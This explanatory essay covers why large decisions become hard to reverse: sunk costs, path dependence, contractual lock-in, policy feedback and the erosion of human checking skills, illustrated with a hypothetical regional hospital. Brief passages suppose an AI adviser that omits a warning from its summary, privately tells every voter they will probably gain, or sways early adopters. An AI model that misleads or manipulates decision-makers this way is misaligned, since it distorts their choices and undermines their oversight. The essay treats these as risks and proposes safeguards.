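Some economists think the textbook rule is too strict. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that it is often rational to consider past spending because it carries information, affects reputation or limits what a person can still afford. After spending 300 million, for instance, the region may have no money left for a different scheme, which would make a half-suitable hospital the best it can get. If it often abandons projects, builders will charge more to work for it. A new minister who learns that two predecessors kept paying after seeing confidential reviews has some reason to think the reviews were favourable.

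These are good reasons, and all of them concern the future. The past spending matters because it changes what the region can expect or do next, so these reasons should be included in the comparison of future costs and benefits, not replace it. However, a minister can claim that almost any project is needed to protect the region's reputation. In the case where the benefit has fallen to 200 million, that claim justifies finishing only if protecting the reputation is worth more than 50 million, and the assembly could ask the minister to defend that figure.

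### Large public projects

The hospital calculation assumed that the remaining cost was known, but for large projects it is usually higher than planned. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects and found overruns in almost nine out of ten, with an average of 28 per cent. With an overrun of that size, the hospital would cost 640 million, more than its original expected benefit of 560 million. An assembly with an accurate estimate would have rejected it. But if the overrun were discovered after the region had spent 300 million, the remaining cost would be 340 million, and finishing would be worth 220 million, compared with 50 million for stopping. A low first estimate can therefore get a project built that an accurate one would have prevented, even if no one later commits the sunk-cost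 error.

Lock-in can also start before the formal decision. *Lock-in and its influence on the project performance of large-scale transportation infrastructure projects* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010) examines two Dutch railways, the Betuweroute freight line and the HSL-South high-speed line. It distinguishes the formal decision to build from the real one, which politicians may make much earlier, when cost estimates are lower. By the time of the official vote, planners have spent years on one option, its supporters have defended it in public, and the alternatives have dropped out. An AI adviser's recommendation just before that vote may come too late to matter. An adviser that helped choose which options to study would have had more influence, and few people would have been watching.

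Some promoters have relied on this openly. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get more plants under construction before the anti-nuclear movement noticed. He expected that nobody sensible would stop them once there were "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". He was partly right, because the benefit needed to justify finishing the plants would have fallen by then. Governments still cancel large projects after heavy spending, as Britain did in 2023 with the northern leg of the HS2 high-speed railway.

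### Contracts that put a price on repeal

A contract can make a decision expensive to reverse even if nobody has built anything. Suppose the hospital contract required the region to pay an additional 150 million on cancellation. Stopping would then cost 100 million instead of recovering 50 million, and the break-even benefit would drop from 250 million to 100 million. With an expected benefit of 200 million, finishing would be the right choice for the region's budget, but without the clause it would be the sunk-cost error. Even an assembly that reasons perfectly has to count the compensation, because it is a future cost.

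In December 2008, Chicago leased about 36,000 parking meters to a private company for 75 years in return for roughly $1.15 billion. The city council approved the deal within days of seeing it. The following year, when the lease was already in force, the city's inspector general calculated that Chicago had received at least $974 million less than the meters would have been worth if the city had kept them.

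Such clauses have a legitimate purpose. They protect an investor who pays in advance for 75 years of parking revenue from a later council that might remove the meters without compensation. Without that protection, a city would get a lower price or no buyer. But the clauses also bind people who had no part in the deal. Chicago's council can still close a street or replace parking spaces with a bus lane, but beyond the limits in the contract it must compensate the company for lost revenue. The city spent most of the $1.15 billion within a few years, and the lease runs until 2084.

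## How do infrastructure and later choices narrow the way back?

A decision can become hard to reverse because other people make plans that depend on it, even when its makers have signed no contract and owe nothing. Companies build beside a new motorway, colleges teach the system that employers use, and families buy homes near a hospital. Each of these choices may be sensible, and nobody has to intend the original decision to last.

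Economists call a process path dependent if its outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. The most common gauge, 1,435 millimetres, comes from the coal tramways near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience. Engineers have usually favoured a wider one. But a new line is worth more if its trains can run on neighbouring tracks, and when a railway replaces worn-out rails, the new ones have to fit the wheels it already owns. More than half of the world's railways still use Stephenson's gauge. Sunk costs alone cannot explain this, since the original equipment wore out long ago.

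### How early choices can settle the outcome

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) showed how chance can decide which option wins. In his model, people arrive one at a time in random order, choose between two technologies, A and B, and never switch. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns, meaning each becomes more valuable to the next user as more people adopt it. The table shows a simple version of the model.

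| | Value of choosing A | Value of choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer A | 10 + number of A users | 8 + number of B users |
| People who prefer B | 8 + number of A users | 10 + number of B users |

Someone who prefers A gets 10 plus the number of A users if she chooses A, and 8 plus the number of B users if she chooses B, so she will choose B once it leads by more than 2. Suppose four of the first five arrivals prefer B and one prefers A, so that B leads by 3. If the sixth person prefers A, she would get 11 from A and 12 from B, so she chooses B. Her choice widens the lead, so everyone after her chooses B too. If A had got three ahead first, everyone afterwards would have chosen A instead.

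*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the lead as a random walk, like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses, which ends when one side is far enough ahead. At the start, each technology has an even chance of winning. If the first person chooses B, its chance rises to two-thirds, and if the second does too, to five-sixths. Assuming that people follow their own preference when the two values are equal, the contest lasts nine arrivals on average. If users affect each other less, so that each one adds only a tenth of a point, the lead has to exceed 20 and the average contest lasts 441 arrivals.

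The subsidy needed to change the outcome is small at first but grows quickly. Before anyone has chosen, a subsidy of slightly more than 2 points would lead everyone to choose A. Once B leads by 100, even people who prefer A would need a subsidy of more than 98 points to choose it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, which presents an earlier version of the model, Arthur (1983) warns governments that small subsidies will not revive an option that has lost, and that large ones may drive out the winner.

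In the model, people choose independently, which may not be true if they share an AI adviser. Without advice, there is a one in eight chance that the first three arrivals all choose B. If all three ask the same system and it persuades them to choose B, later arrivals will choose B too, because by then it will be the better choice for them. The opinion changes in the experiments on AI conversations mostly faded within a year, but that would make no difference here, because later arrivals would not need to be persuaded.

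### Where increasing returns come from

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, takes four sources of increasing returns from Arthur's work. Large fixed costs favour whatever already exists, because more users can share them. People also learn to operate a system better and find ways to improve it. Coordination matters when a choice becomes more valuable as others make it too, as with cars, which need roads, garages and filling stations. Expectations can have a similar effect, because people who don't want to end up with the losing option choose the one they expect to win.

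Pierson argues that politics is at least as prone to this as the economy. A dissatisfied customer can buy from someone else, but a law binds everyone, and citizens can rarely adopt a different one by themselves. Political institutions also depend on each other, and those in power can use their authority to strengthen their position. It is often hard to tell whether a policy has worked. The forces that might correct a mistake are also weaker, because competition is limited, politicians have short time horizons, and most political systems make it harder to change a policy than to keep it.

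This is a good argument for expecting policies to persist, but persistence alone does not make a policy bad. In the version of the model above, B's victory is no worse overall than A's would have been, because equal numbers of people prefer each. Arthur therefore also considered a case in which one technology is better for everyone in the long run.

In that case, the first user gets 10 points from A but only 4 from B. A's value rises by 1 point for every ten people who use it, and B's rises by 3, so with over thirty users B is worth more than A would be with the same number. But the first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and no one ever chooses B. If each user's gain depends only on how many came before, a hundred users of A gain 1,450 points in total, while a hundred users of B would gain 1,750.

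### Could anyone have done better?

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that anyone who knew these figures could profit by preventing the mistake. If a company owned B, it could pay the first ten users 6 points each and the next ten 3 points each. These payments, about 90 points in total, would bring B level with A, and the company could recover them by charging later users. A landowner could do the same for a new business district by offering cheap leases to the first firms. The bad outcome can therefore occur only if nobody knows enough to foresee it, or if those who do cannot gain by preventing it.

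They accept that early choices often have lasting effects, but distinguish three degrees of path dependence according to whether anyone could have done better.

| Degree | What it means | How it might arise in the hospital plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice has lasting effects, but no other choice would have been better | The region picks one of two equally good sites |
| Second | The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time | A treatment invented years later works best in small hospitals |
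| Third | Someone knew of a better option, or could have found out, and the group could have taken it | A survey had already shown that patients could not reach the site |

In their view, only third-degree path dependence is a real failure, and they know of no convincing case in which a market has sustained one. They point out that Sony's Betamax video recorder lost to VHS despite reaching American shops about two years earlier. VHS tapes ran for longer, and within months of its launch VHS was outselling Betamax. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

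Third-degree path dependence also matters most for judging a decision. A group deserves criticism for ignoring a better option it could have known about, but not for failing to predict an unforeseeable invention. By the same standard, a group should reverse a decision if a better alternative exists today and is worth the full cost of switching, whoever was to blame for the original choice. Lock-in, in which a decision persists although a better alternative was or still is available, corresponds to third-degree path dependence.

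But Liebowitz and Margolis are too quick to dismiss the second degree. A region that could not have foreseen its mistake still has the wrong hospital. If it knows in advance that surprises are likely, it may be willing to pay for a design it can change later.

An AI adviser can also make it harder to say what a group could have known. Suppose the adviser's full analysis warns of falling population, but its summary for the assembly omits this. The members did not know about the warning and may have had no reason to ask. But Liebowitz and Margolis require only that someone has the information or could obtain it, so this would be a third-degree error if the assembly could still have chosen a better plan.

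### The dispute over the keyboard

The best-known argument about these degrees concerns the QWERTY keyboard. David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) argues that QWERTY won through an accident of timing. Typing schools first taught touch-typing on QWERTY machines, so offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936 that was supposedly much faster, but few people adopted it. David repeated a claim from a wartime US Navy study that retraining a typist paid for itself within ten days. If that was right, employers had been passing up a large return for decades.

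In Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), Liebowitz and Margolis describe tracking down a copy of the study at an organisation that promoted Dvorak's keyboard. In the study, 14 typists who retrained on the new layout improved from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent. Another 18 had extra training on QWERTY and gained only 28 per cent. But the researchers compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four for the QWERTY group. Averaging the early tests by itself cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, had apparently run the experiment himself.

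A more careful test for the US government's General Services Administration in the 1950s suggested the opposite. Ten typists trained on Dvorak's layout for four hours a day and needed more than 25 days to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists of similar skill who were also being trained.

Each side was partly right. Puffert accepts that retraining would cost more than it was worth, which removes the evidence for a third-degree failure. But he also cites the ergonomics expert Donald Norman's estimate that QWERTY is about 10 per cent less efficient than the alternatives, while Liebowitz and Margolis put Dvorak's advantage at 6 per cent at most. Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's point about the typing schools, so earlier events may well explain why the layout prevailed. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical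 economics’*, replied that path dependence does not imply inefficiency and that inefficiency was never his main interest, although his original article had said that the industry settled on the wrong system.

Laboratory evidence also favours the sceptics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites an experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found no case in which market participants stayed with an inferior product. The implications for public decisions are less clear. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their conclusion to private markets and acknowledge that less is known about other settings. A company that owned a better keyboard could advertise it and offer free training, but nobody owns the option of three small hospitals or can profit from its adoption. Pierson similarly notes that no one can patent a better institution.

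### What keeps a city where it is

Two studies of cities tested how far history, rather than geography, keeps people in one place. In 2012 the economists Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin examined American portage sites, where rapids or waterfalls forced traders to unload their boats and carry goods overland. Towns grew there, and some also used the falling water to power mills. Both advantages became obsolete long ago, but population is still concentrated at these sites. If people simply followed natural advantages, the towns should have shrunk until they resembled other places along the same rivers.

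Donald Davis and David Weinstein had published rather different evidence in 2002, from a study of Japanese cities after the Second World War. Allied bombing had destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 of them. If a city's size depended mainly on the people and businesses that had already gathered there, such a shock should have left some cities permanently smaller relative to others. But most returned to their earlier relative size within about fifteen years, and even Hiroshima and Nagasaki recovered. Davis and Weinstein concluded that lasting features of a place largely determine where people settle, while increasing returns affect how densely.

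The Japanese result gives reason to doubt that just any early accident can decide where a city will be. History may still matter, though, because the bombing left land ownership, many transport routes and people's expectations of return in place. The American towns are stronger evidence of path dependence, since they stayed after the original reason for them disappeared. Both findings are discouraging for someone trying to reverse a decision about location, because activity may remain after its original purpose has gone and may come back even after the buildings have been destroyed. But if Davis and Weinstein are right about geography, a hospital on a poor site should attract less development around it, which would make it easier to move.

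### When other people build around a decision

Complementary investment is spending that is worth more if an earlier decision stands. It can preserve a bad arrangement, as it did with British coal wagons. Until the mid-twentieth century, British railways carried coal in small, old-fashioned wagons, many of which belonged to the mines. According to Peter Scott's research, as described by Puffert, larger wagons controlled by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent.

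The railways could not get most of that return for themselves. They would have saved little until a large share of the old wagons was gone, and the law required them to carry the old wagons at set rates or compensate the owners. The old wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines.

This may be a third-degree failure, although Scott did not estimate what it would have cost to change the law and the ownership earlier. Liebowitz and Margolis could reply that the change was not worthwhile if those costs were high enough. But if every obstacle to change counts as a cost, almost any surviving arrangement will look efficient. It is more useful to ask who could remove the obstacle, and in this case Parliament had the power to do so.

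In 2000 Gregory Unruh applied similar reasoning to fossil fuels and called the result carbon lock-in. Petrol cars depend on refineries, filling stations and mechanics, while power stations depend on fuel suppliers, electricity grids and specialised engineers. Governments have built taxes, regulations and public agencies around both. Unruh argued that these technologies and institutions developed together and now support each other. On his account, a cleaner technology has to compete with the whole system, so it may spread slowly even where it would be cheaper.

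The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2022 that existing fossil-fuel infrastructure would emit about 660 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over its remaining life if its owners ran it as they had in the past. Limiting warming to 1.5 degrees allowed for only about 510 billion tonnes from all sources. The owners could still avoid some of these emissions by closing plants early.

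Complementary investment can help a replacement too. Norway taxed electric cars lightly for many years, companies built chargers for them, and by 2024 almost nine in ten new cars sold there were fully electric. But roughly seven in ten cars on the road still burned fuel, because people keep their cars for a long time.

### The hospital after ten years

Suppose that in the tenth year of the hospital plan, with roads, housing and nurse training all centred on the new site, the assembly considers returning most care to the three towns. It expects a benefit of 250 million for 200 million of its own spending, a gain of 50 million in the region's budget. But homeowners, the bus company and the college would lose 80 million on things they bought or built because of the hospital. With these losses included in the reversal cost, going back would leave the region's people 30 million worse off. The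 assembly should also subtract from that cost any gains to other people, such as homeowners in the three towns, whose homes might rise in value.

Even if reversal is worthwhile overall, nobody may want to act first. The college will not train nurses in a town without a hospital, the hospital cannot open without nurses, and doctors will not move there until they are confident it will stay open. The assembly controls the roads and its own spending, but it cannot order families or doctors to move. It would have to convince all of them that the new decision would last, which is harder when it has just reversed the previous one.

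These investments can also begin before the hospital opens. A builder, the bus company and the college might each ask an AI system whether the region is likely to go through with its plan. If they all use the same system and it predicts that the plan will go ahead, they may commit their money within the same few months, which would make the forecast more likely to come true. The assembly could then find reversal very expensive even though the hospital is only half built.

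## How does a decision change the people who could reverse it?

Money, buildings and other people's plans make a decision harder to undo. A decision can also change the people who would have to vote to undo it. They may start to benefit from it or grow to like it. Some may leave and others arrive, and those who stay may lose the ability to judge it. Political scientists use the term policy feedback for a policy's effect on the interests, groups and opinions that later determine what happens to it.

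### How a policy creates its own defenders

Congress could repeal Social Security, the American public pension, by an ordinary vote, but the programme is notoriously hard to reform even modestly. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, explain that it mobilised and strengthened its defenders. President Franklin Roosevelt intended this, and boasted that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". Workers paid for their pensions through a payroll tax, so they felt they had earned them. Levinson and Sachs call such a policy functionally entrenched, because politics protects it rather than any legal bar to repeal.

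A government can also protect its position by weakening its opponents. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislature sharply restricted collective bargaining by public employees, whose unions usually help Democrats with money and organisation. The law exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. The Republican leader in the state senate said that if the unions lost their money, President Obama would find it much harder to win.

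American courts and legal scholars are suspicious of formal entrenchment, such as a statute that declares itself unrepealable. Levinson and Sachs argue that courts and scholars have no consistent reason to ignore functional entrenchment, which can produce the same result. But they concede that functional entrenchment has no clear boundary. Any pension scheme that works will have pensioners who defend it, and their support is both a reason to keep the scheme and an obstacle to changing it. The Wisconsin law is more troubling because it could last without satisfying anyone, as long as it left its opponents with less money.

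### Why winning once can be enough

A policy can gain a majority even if nobody designed it to. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) showed how this happens when people do not know in advance whether they will benefit. The table gives a simplified version of their example with 100 voters.

| Group | Voters | Effect of the reform on each | Vote beforehand | Vote afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
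| Know they will gain | 40 | +1 | For | For |
| Will gain but don't know it | 20 | +1 | Against | For |
| Will lose but don't know it | 40 | −1 | Against | Against |

The 60 uncertain voters know only that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose. Each therefore has a one in three chance of gaining 1 and a two in three chance of losing 1, for an expected loss of a third. They all vote against the reform, and it fails by 60 to 40, although it would make the group better off by 20 in total. If it came into force anyway, the 20 who gained would find out, and the group would vote 60 to 40 to keep it. The voters' tastes don't change, and none of them is irrational or afraid of risk.

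Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that most of them will regret. Suppose 10 of 100 voters know they will gain 9 each. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 9 each and 70 will lose 2 each, but none of them knows who will gain. Each uncertain voter expects to gain about 0.4, so the reform passes unanimously. Afterwards, 70 of the 100 would vote to repeal it. Fernandez and Rodrik point out that voters can correct this mistake because adopting a reform shows them who lost, whereas they learn nothing from rejecting one and will reject it again next time.

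In Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, authoritarian governments opened the economy to trade against the wishes of business, and business then became the policy's firmest defender. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) think business resisted at first because few firms could tell beforehand whether they would gain from the reform.

Passing the reform in the table requires changing only 11 of the 60 opposing votes. One open AI conversation with each opponent would be enough if it were as persuasive as those Kalla tested. Once the reform is in force, 60 voters want to keep it for reasons of their own.

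In this example the persuader would have helped the group. An AI adviser could achieve the same result honestly by working out which uncertain voters would gain and telling them. But an adviser that talks to each voter privately could also tell all 60 that they will probably be among the winners, and no voter would see that these forecasts cannot all be right. The group could protect itself by asking the adviser to publish how many winners it has predicted in total.

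Promises of compensation are less secure than the reform they help to pass. If every winner in the table agreed to pay 0.75 into a fund for the losers, each winner would still gain 0.25 and each loser would end up 0.125 ahead, so everyone would have a reason to vote for the reform. Once it passed, though, the 60 winners would have enough votes to keep the reform and cancel the payments. Fernandez and Rodrik warn that the temptation to do this limits what such promises can achieve.

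They also assumed that a second vote would remove reforms that informed voters would never have accepted. Ciccone (2004), in a comment also called *Resistance to Reform*, showed that such reforms can survive a second vote even in their own model, because people adjust to a reform once it has passed. Suppose a reform raises pay in one industry by 6 a year for two years and slightly raises the price of its products. A worker elsewhere can take a course costing 6 and then move to that industry. She learns only after the course whether moving will cost her 1 or 8, which are equally likely. Before accounting for the higher prices, she expects to gain 1.5 on average, so she supports the reform and takes the course.

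If the cost turns out to be 8, she still moves, because she will earn 12 in extra pay. She has now spent 14 to earn 12. If she had known this at the start, she would have stayed put and voted against a reform that only raised the prices she paid. But by the second vote, all her costs are in the past and repeal would take away 6 in pay, so she votes to keep the reform. With enough workers like her, a reform that informed voters would have rejected can pass and then survive. A nurse who moved house to work at the region's new hospital could be in the same position.

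### How Stockholm came to like its congestion charge

In the trade example, people's circumstances change but their tastes do not. Stockholm's congestion charge is the best-documented case in which people's opinions changed. The mayor had promised before the 2002 election not to allow road tolls, but the Green party demanded a trial in return for supporting the national government. Opponents called for a referendum, expecting to win it, and it took place in September 2006, after the trial.

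From January 2006, drivers paid one to two euros each time they crossed a line around Stockholm's inner city on a weekday. Eliasson (2014) reports in *The Stockholm congestion charges* that traffic across the line fell by about 22 per cent and congestion by 30 to 50 per cent. The charge stopped before the referendum, in which 53 per cent voted to keep it, and it returned permanently in August 2007. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, also by Eliasson, brings together six surveys that asked people how they would vote, and its percentages exclude the undecided.

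| Survey | Stage | Would vote for the charge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Public debate before the trial | 43 |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34 |
| 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53 |
| 2007 | Four months after the permanent return | 65 |
| 2010 | In operation | 67 |
| 2011 | In operation | 68 |

Eliasson found little evidence that support rose because people saw the traffic improve. Beliefs about the charge's effect on congestion became only slightly more favourable in 2006 and did not change in 2007, when support rose by another 12 points. By 2011 they were back to about their 2004 level, while support stayed high. Even among people who said the charge had no effect, support had more than tripled from its lowest point. Self-interest does not explain the change either. Support rose from 15 to 53 per cent among car owners who paid often, and followed a similar path among people without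 a car.

People also underestimated how much their own behaviour had changed. Private car trips across the line fell by around 30 per cent, but residents' reports implied a fall of only 5 to 10 per cent. They forgot their earlier opinions as well. In 2006, 29 per cent of respondents were supporters who said they had become more positive that year. When the 2007 survey asked about 2006, only 13 per cent said so.

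One explanation for the change is status quo bias, a preference for the present arrangement simply because it exists. It can come from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Suppose a charge costs a driver 20 kronor and saves her time she values at 15 kronor, and she feels losses twice as strongly as gains. Before the charge begins, she opposes it because the gain of 15 is smaller than a loss that feels like 40. Once it is in place, her income, her journey and the value she puts on time stay the same, but she now wants to keep the charge because repeal would return 20 kronor and cost her time that feels worth 30.

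Another explanation Eliasson suggests is that few people have an opinion about the efficient use of road space, so they borrow one from a more familiar subject. People who see the charge as a tax will probably dislike it, while those who see it as environmental protection will probably approve. It may also have helped that the crowded trains and technical failures people had feared did not happen.

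In 2006 every party in Stockholm except the Greens opposed the congestion charge, and by 2007 every party supported it. The politicians changed sides because of an infrastructure package the city had negotiated in between. *Long-term effects of the Swedish congestion charges* (Börjesson, 2017) explains that the package combined revenue from the charge with an equal amount of national money. Anyone who proposed repeal would then have had to say which projects to cancel.

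### Cities where approval was weaker

Gothenburg introduced a similar charge in January 2013. In *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016) report that support rose there too, based on surveys of residents before and after the charge began. They attribute most of the rise to status quo bias and none of it to benefits that exceeded people's expectations.

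This was not enough to win a consultative referendum in September 2014, in which 57 per cent of voters opposed the charge. Gothenburg's politicians kept it and raised the peak rate four months later. The city had an infrastructure deal like Stockholm's, and all its established parties had backed the charge, but support later declined. Börjesson suggests that the higher rate had little effect on traffic, that the money went to poor-value rail projects, and that people came to see the charge as just another tax. She also reports that support in Stockholm declined after a similar revision in 2016, whereas *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, a ten-year review, describes support there as increasing.

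Stockholm is an unusually strong case of public opinion shifting after a policy takes effect. Norway's toll rings in Oslo, Bergen and Trondheim gained supporters after they opened, but only Bergen's won a majority. Changes in opinion about food policy have been even smaller. *Acceptability of policies targeting dietary behaviours and physical activity*, a systematic review, cites a survey in which staff support for a school food policy rose from 77 to 83 per cent in eight years.

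New York began charging most drivers to enter Manhattan below 60th Street in January 2025. The transport authority counted about 11 per cent fewer vehicles in the zone over the first year. In *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, the Association for Psychological Science predicted that motorists would come to view the charge at least slightly more favourably, however it affected their commutes. The federal government tried to withdraw its approval in February 2025, and the charge stayed in place at first because a court temporarily blocked the attempt that May, not because of drivers' opinions.

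### Approval that arrives within days

The New York prediction rests on research by the psychologist Kristin Laurin. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) tested whether people think better of a change as soon as it takes effect, before they can have learned much about its results. In San Francisco, she surveyed 29 people just before a ban on selling plastic water bottles and 50 others the following week, and the later group was more favourable. In Ontario, she surveyed smokers before a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, and again around the time it began. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018), those who answered again just after the ban began recalled having smoked less in the forbidden places than they had first reported, while those who answered again just before it began did not change their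 estimates.

The largest of the three studies followed 621 Americans through Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports that nearly twice as many participants became more positive about him as became more negative in the three days afterwards. This was true even of people who said they had learned nothing new and thought he had performed badly at the ceremony.

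Three days are too few to judge a presidency, so learning does not easily explain this change. Laurin concludes that polls taken before a new policy overestimate how much opposition will remain once the policy starts. She is probably right, but the studies do not show how long the effect lasts, and the San Francisco sample was very small. An adviser could also misuse the finding by telling a government that opposition to almost any plan will soften. Softer opposition would not justify the plan, because people rationalise bad decisions as well as good ones.

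### Does later approval show that the decision was right?

Suppose that 70 per cent of the region's residents approve of the large hospital in its tenth year. If the assembly had kept the three small hospitals, perhaps 70 per cent would now approve of those. In that case the approval gives no reason to prefer either choice, although supporters of the large hospital would naturally say it proved them right. An AI adviser that forecasts future approval of its recommendation should therefore also forecast how many people would approve of each alternative if it were chosen instead.

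The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit examined this problem for individuals in 2006. She described a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become boring, like his friends who were parents. He had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy. The result was what he had feared by his old standards but a success by his new ones, and it is not obvious which standards should count. In her account, big decisions change the person who makes them, cannot be taken back, and leave the person aware of the life not chosen.

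Ullmann-Margalit called it opting when someone knowingly faces a life-changing choice, and drifting when they reach a new life by small steps without ever facing the decision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) applies this distinction to people and groups who rely on AI. A system that ranks the options and attaches a probability to each can make a future seem more settled than it is. People then appear to choose, although the system has already determined which options look realistic. Ji's argument is philosophical and not based on measurements, but it shows why satisfaction is a poor test of how a group decided, since people can drift into something they like or knowingly choose something they come to regret.

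Approval still matters when a group considers reversal. Residents who have grown fond of the hospital would feel its loss, and the assembly should count that against reversal. But if they have only adapted to the hospital, they would probably adapt to its replacement too, so the assembly should treat the loss as temporary. If they approve because patients now survive more often, the loss would last as long as reversal kept the survival rate lower. The assembly therefore needs to know whether people approve because they have learned something about the decision or because they have adapted to it.

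### Telling learning from adaptation

Learning and adaptation both raise approval, but they should leave different traces.

| What to check | If people have learned | If people have adapted |
|---|---|---|
| When opinion changes | After results become known | As soon as the decision takes effect |
| Whose opinion changes | Mainly people who know about the results | Also people who think nothing has improved |
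| What outsiders think when given the same facts | They approve too | They are less favourable |
| What bad results do | Support falls | Support mostly holds |

Much of the change in Stockholm counts as adaptation under the second of these checks. The charge may still be a good policy. Traffic counts, which are better evidence for it than the polls, showed that congestion fell substantially.

The assembly should measure a policy's results separately, as well as asking residents whether it worked. Börjesson told KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, that people who like the charges are more likely to believe in their benefits, and that believing in the benefits makes people like the charges more. The assembly should also record residents' opinions before the hospital opens, since people in Stockholm could not remember their earlier opinions. It could ask residents then which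 results would change their minds.

Another method is to ask about an option without revealing that it is the current one. In *Status quo bias drives public support for drug policy in the USA*, Hamrak and Simonovits (2026) asked Americans about real drugs and about invented ones with matching properties. Support for legality was 24 to 62 percentage points higher for alcohol, tobacco and aspirin than for their invented counterparts. Telling people how harmful experts consider alcohol reduced support for its legality by 18 points. For alcohol and tobacco together, accurate information removed only about a third of the gap.

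If most of the attachment to legal drugs came from mistaken beliefs about harm, correcting those beliefs should have removed most of the gap. The remaining gap may be due to adaptation, but some of it could reflect knowledge. People have seen alcohol used all their lives, and a short description of an invented drug cannot convey all they have learned. The same problem would arise if the region asked people elsewhere to compare two unnamed hospital systems, because they would lack local experience as well as local loyalty.

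### When different people decide

A policy can gain a majority without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 52 of every 100 voters in the region oppose the large hospital and 48 support it. Over ten years, six opponents leave the outlying valleys because they can no longer reach a hospital easily, and six hospital employees who support it move in. The hospital now has a majority of 54 to 46. A poll of current residents would show growing approval, but it would leave out the people the decision harmed most. Researchers can avoid this mistake by following the same people over time, including those who move away.

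Governments can also change the electorate on purpose. Levinson and Sachs imagine a coalition that protects its climate policy by driving polluting industries abroad, where they no longer take part in national politics. Or the coalition could hand decisions to a sympathetic agency that later elections will affect less. The region could do something similar by giving control of the hospital's future to a board of the hospital's senior staff. The assembly could still abolish the board, but until then, the people with the most reason to keep the hospital would decide what information to collect about it.

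Even Stockholm's result depended on who voted. Some neighbouring municipalities held their own referendums, which had no legal force. With all the votes added together, a majority opposed the charge. The combined vote was not a fair sample of the area either, because the only neighbouring municipalities that held referendums were those with centre-right majorities, where polls already showed opposition.

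### Losing the ability to judge without the adviser

A group can also keep the same members while they become worse at judging. If an assembly relies on an AI adviser for years, it may no longer have people who can tell when the adviser is wrong. It would still have the authority, and perhaps the willingness, to reverse a decision, but it would have to ask the adviser whether reversal was needed.

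*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) uses game theory to explain how this could happen even if everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose each of a board's nine members can check the AI's analysis. Checking takes time and effort worth 3 to the member who does it, and improves the decision by an amount worth 1 to each of the nine. If everyone checks, each member ends up 6 better off than if nobody does. But each member gains only 1 from her own check, less than the 3 she puts in. She therefore does better by leaving the work to others, and if they all reason this way, nobody checks.

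At that stage the board could solve the problem by requiring its members to check. But suppose they lose practice and, after some years, the effort of each member's check rises to 10. That check still adds only 9 to the whole board's benefit, so even a board that acts together would have no reason to resume checking without first paying for retraining. Hila argues that institutional rules and open discussion can prevent this kind of lock-in, and they would be easiest to introduce while members still have the skills.

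This is a model, and evidence that such a loss occurs in government is lacking. The nearest measurements come from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. After the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it, down from 28.4 per cent before. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the drop. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from judging a hospital plan.

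Most assembly members could never have forecast patient numbers themselves, so they lose no skill by asking an AI system instead of a consultant. The region's own planners can make these forecasts, but if they stop, or leave and the region does not replace them, nobody on its staff will be able to say whether the figures in the adviser's next report are plausible. The region could keep that ability by having its planners prepare some of their own forecasts each year before they see the adviser's.

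## How often are large decisions reversed, and what made it possible?

Governments reverse large decisions fairly often, especially in the first ten years, so a region that has sold its old hospitals and lost its own planners may still be able to reverse its decision. The United States has repealed a constitutional amendment, and Britain replaced a national tax three years after extending it to England and Wales.

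### Survival rates

The best figures cover American federal programmes. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed all 2,059 programmes that began between 1971 and 2003, in a study published in 2010, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, summarised the findings in an interview with the Niskanen Center. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5 per cent chance of ending or changing substantially, and about a 1 per cent chance of ending outright. At those rates, between 34 and 40 of every 100 programmes would end or change substantially within a decade. About 15 per cent ended within twenty years. Programmes that survived their first decade were much more likely to continue unaltered.

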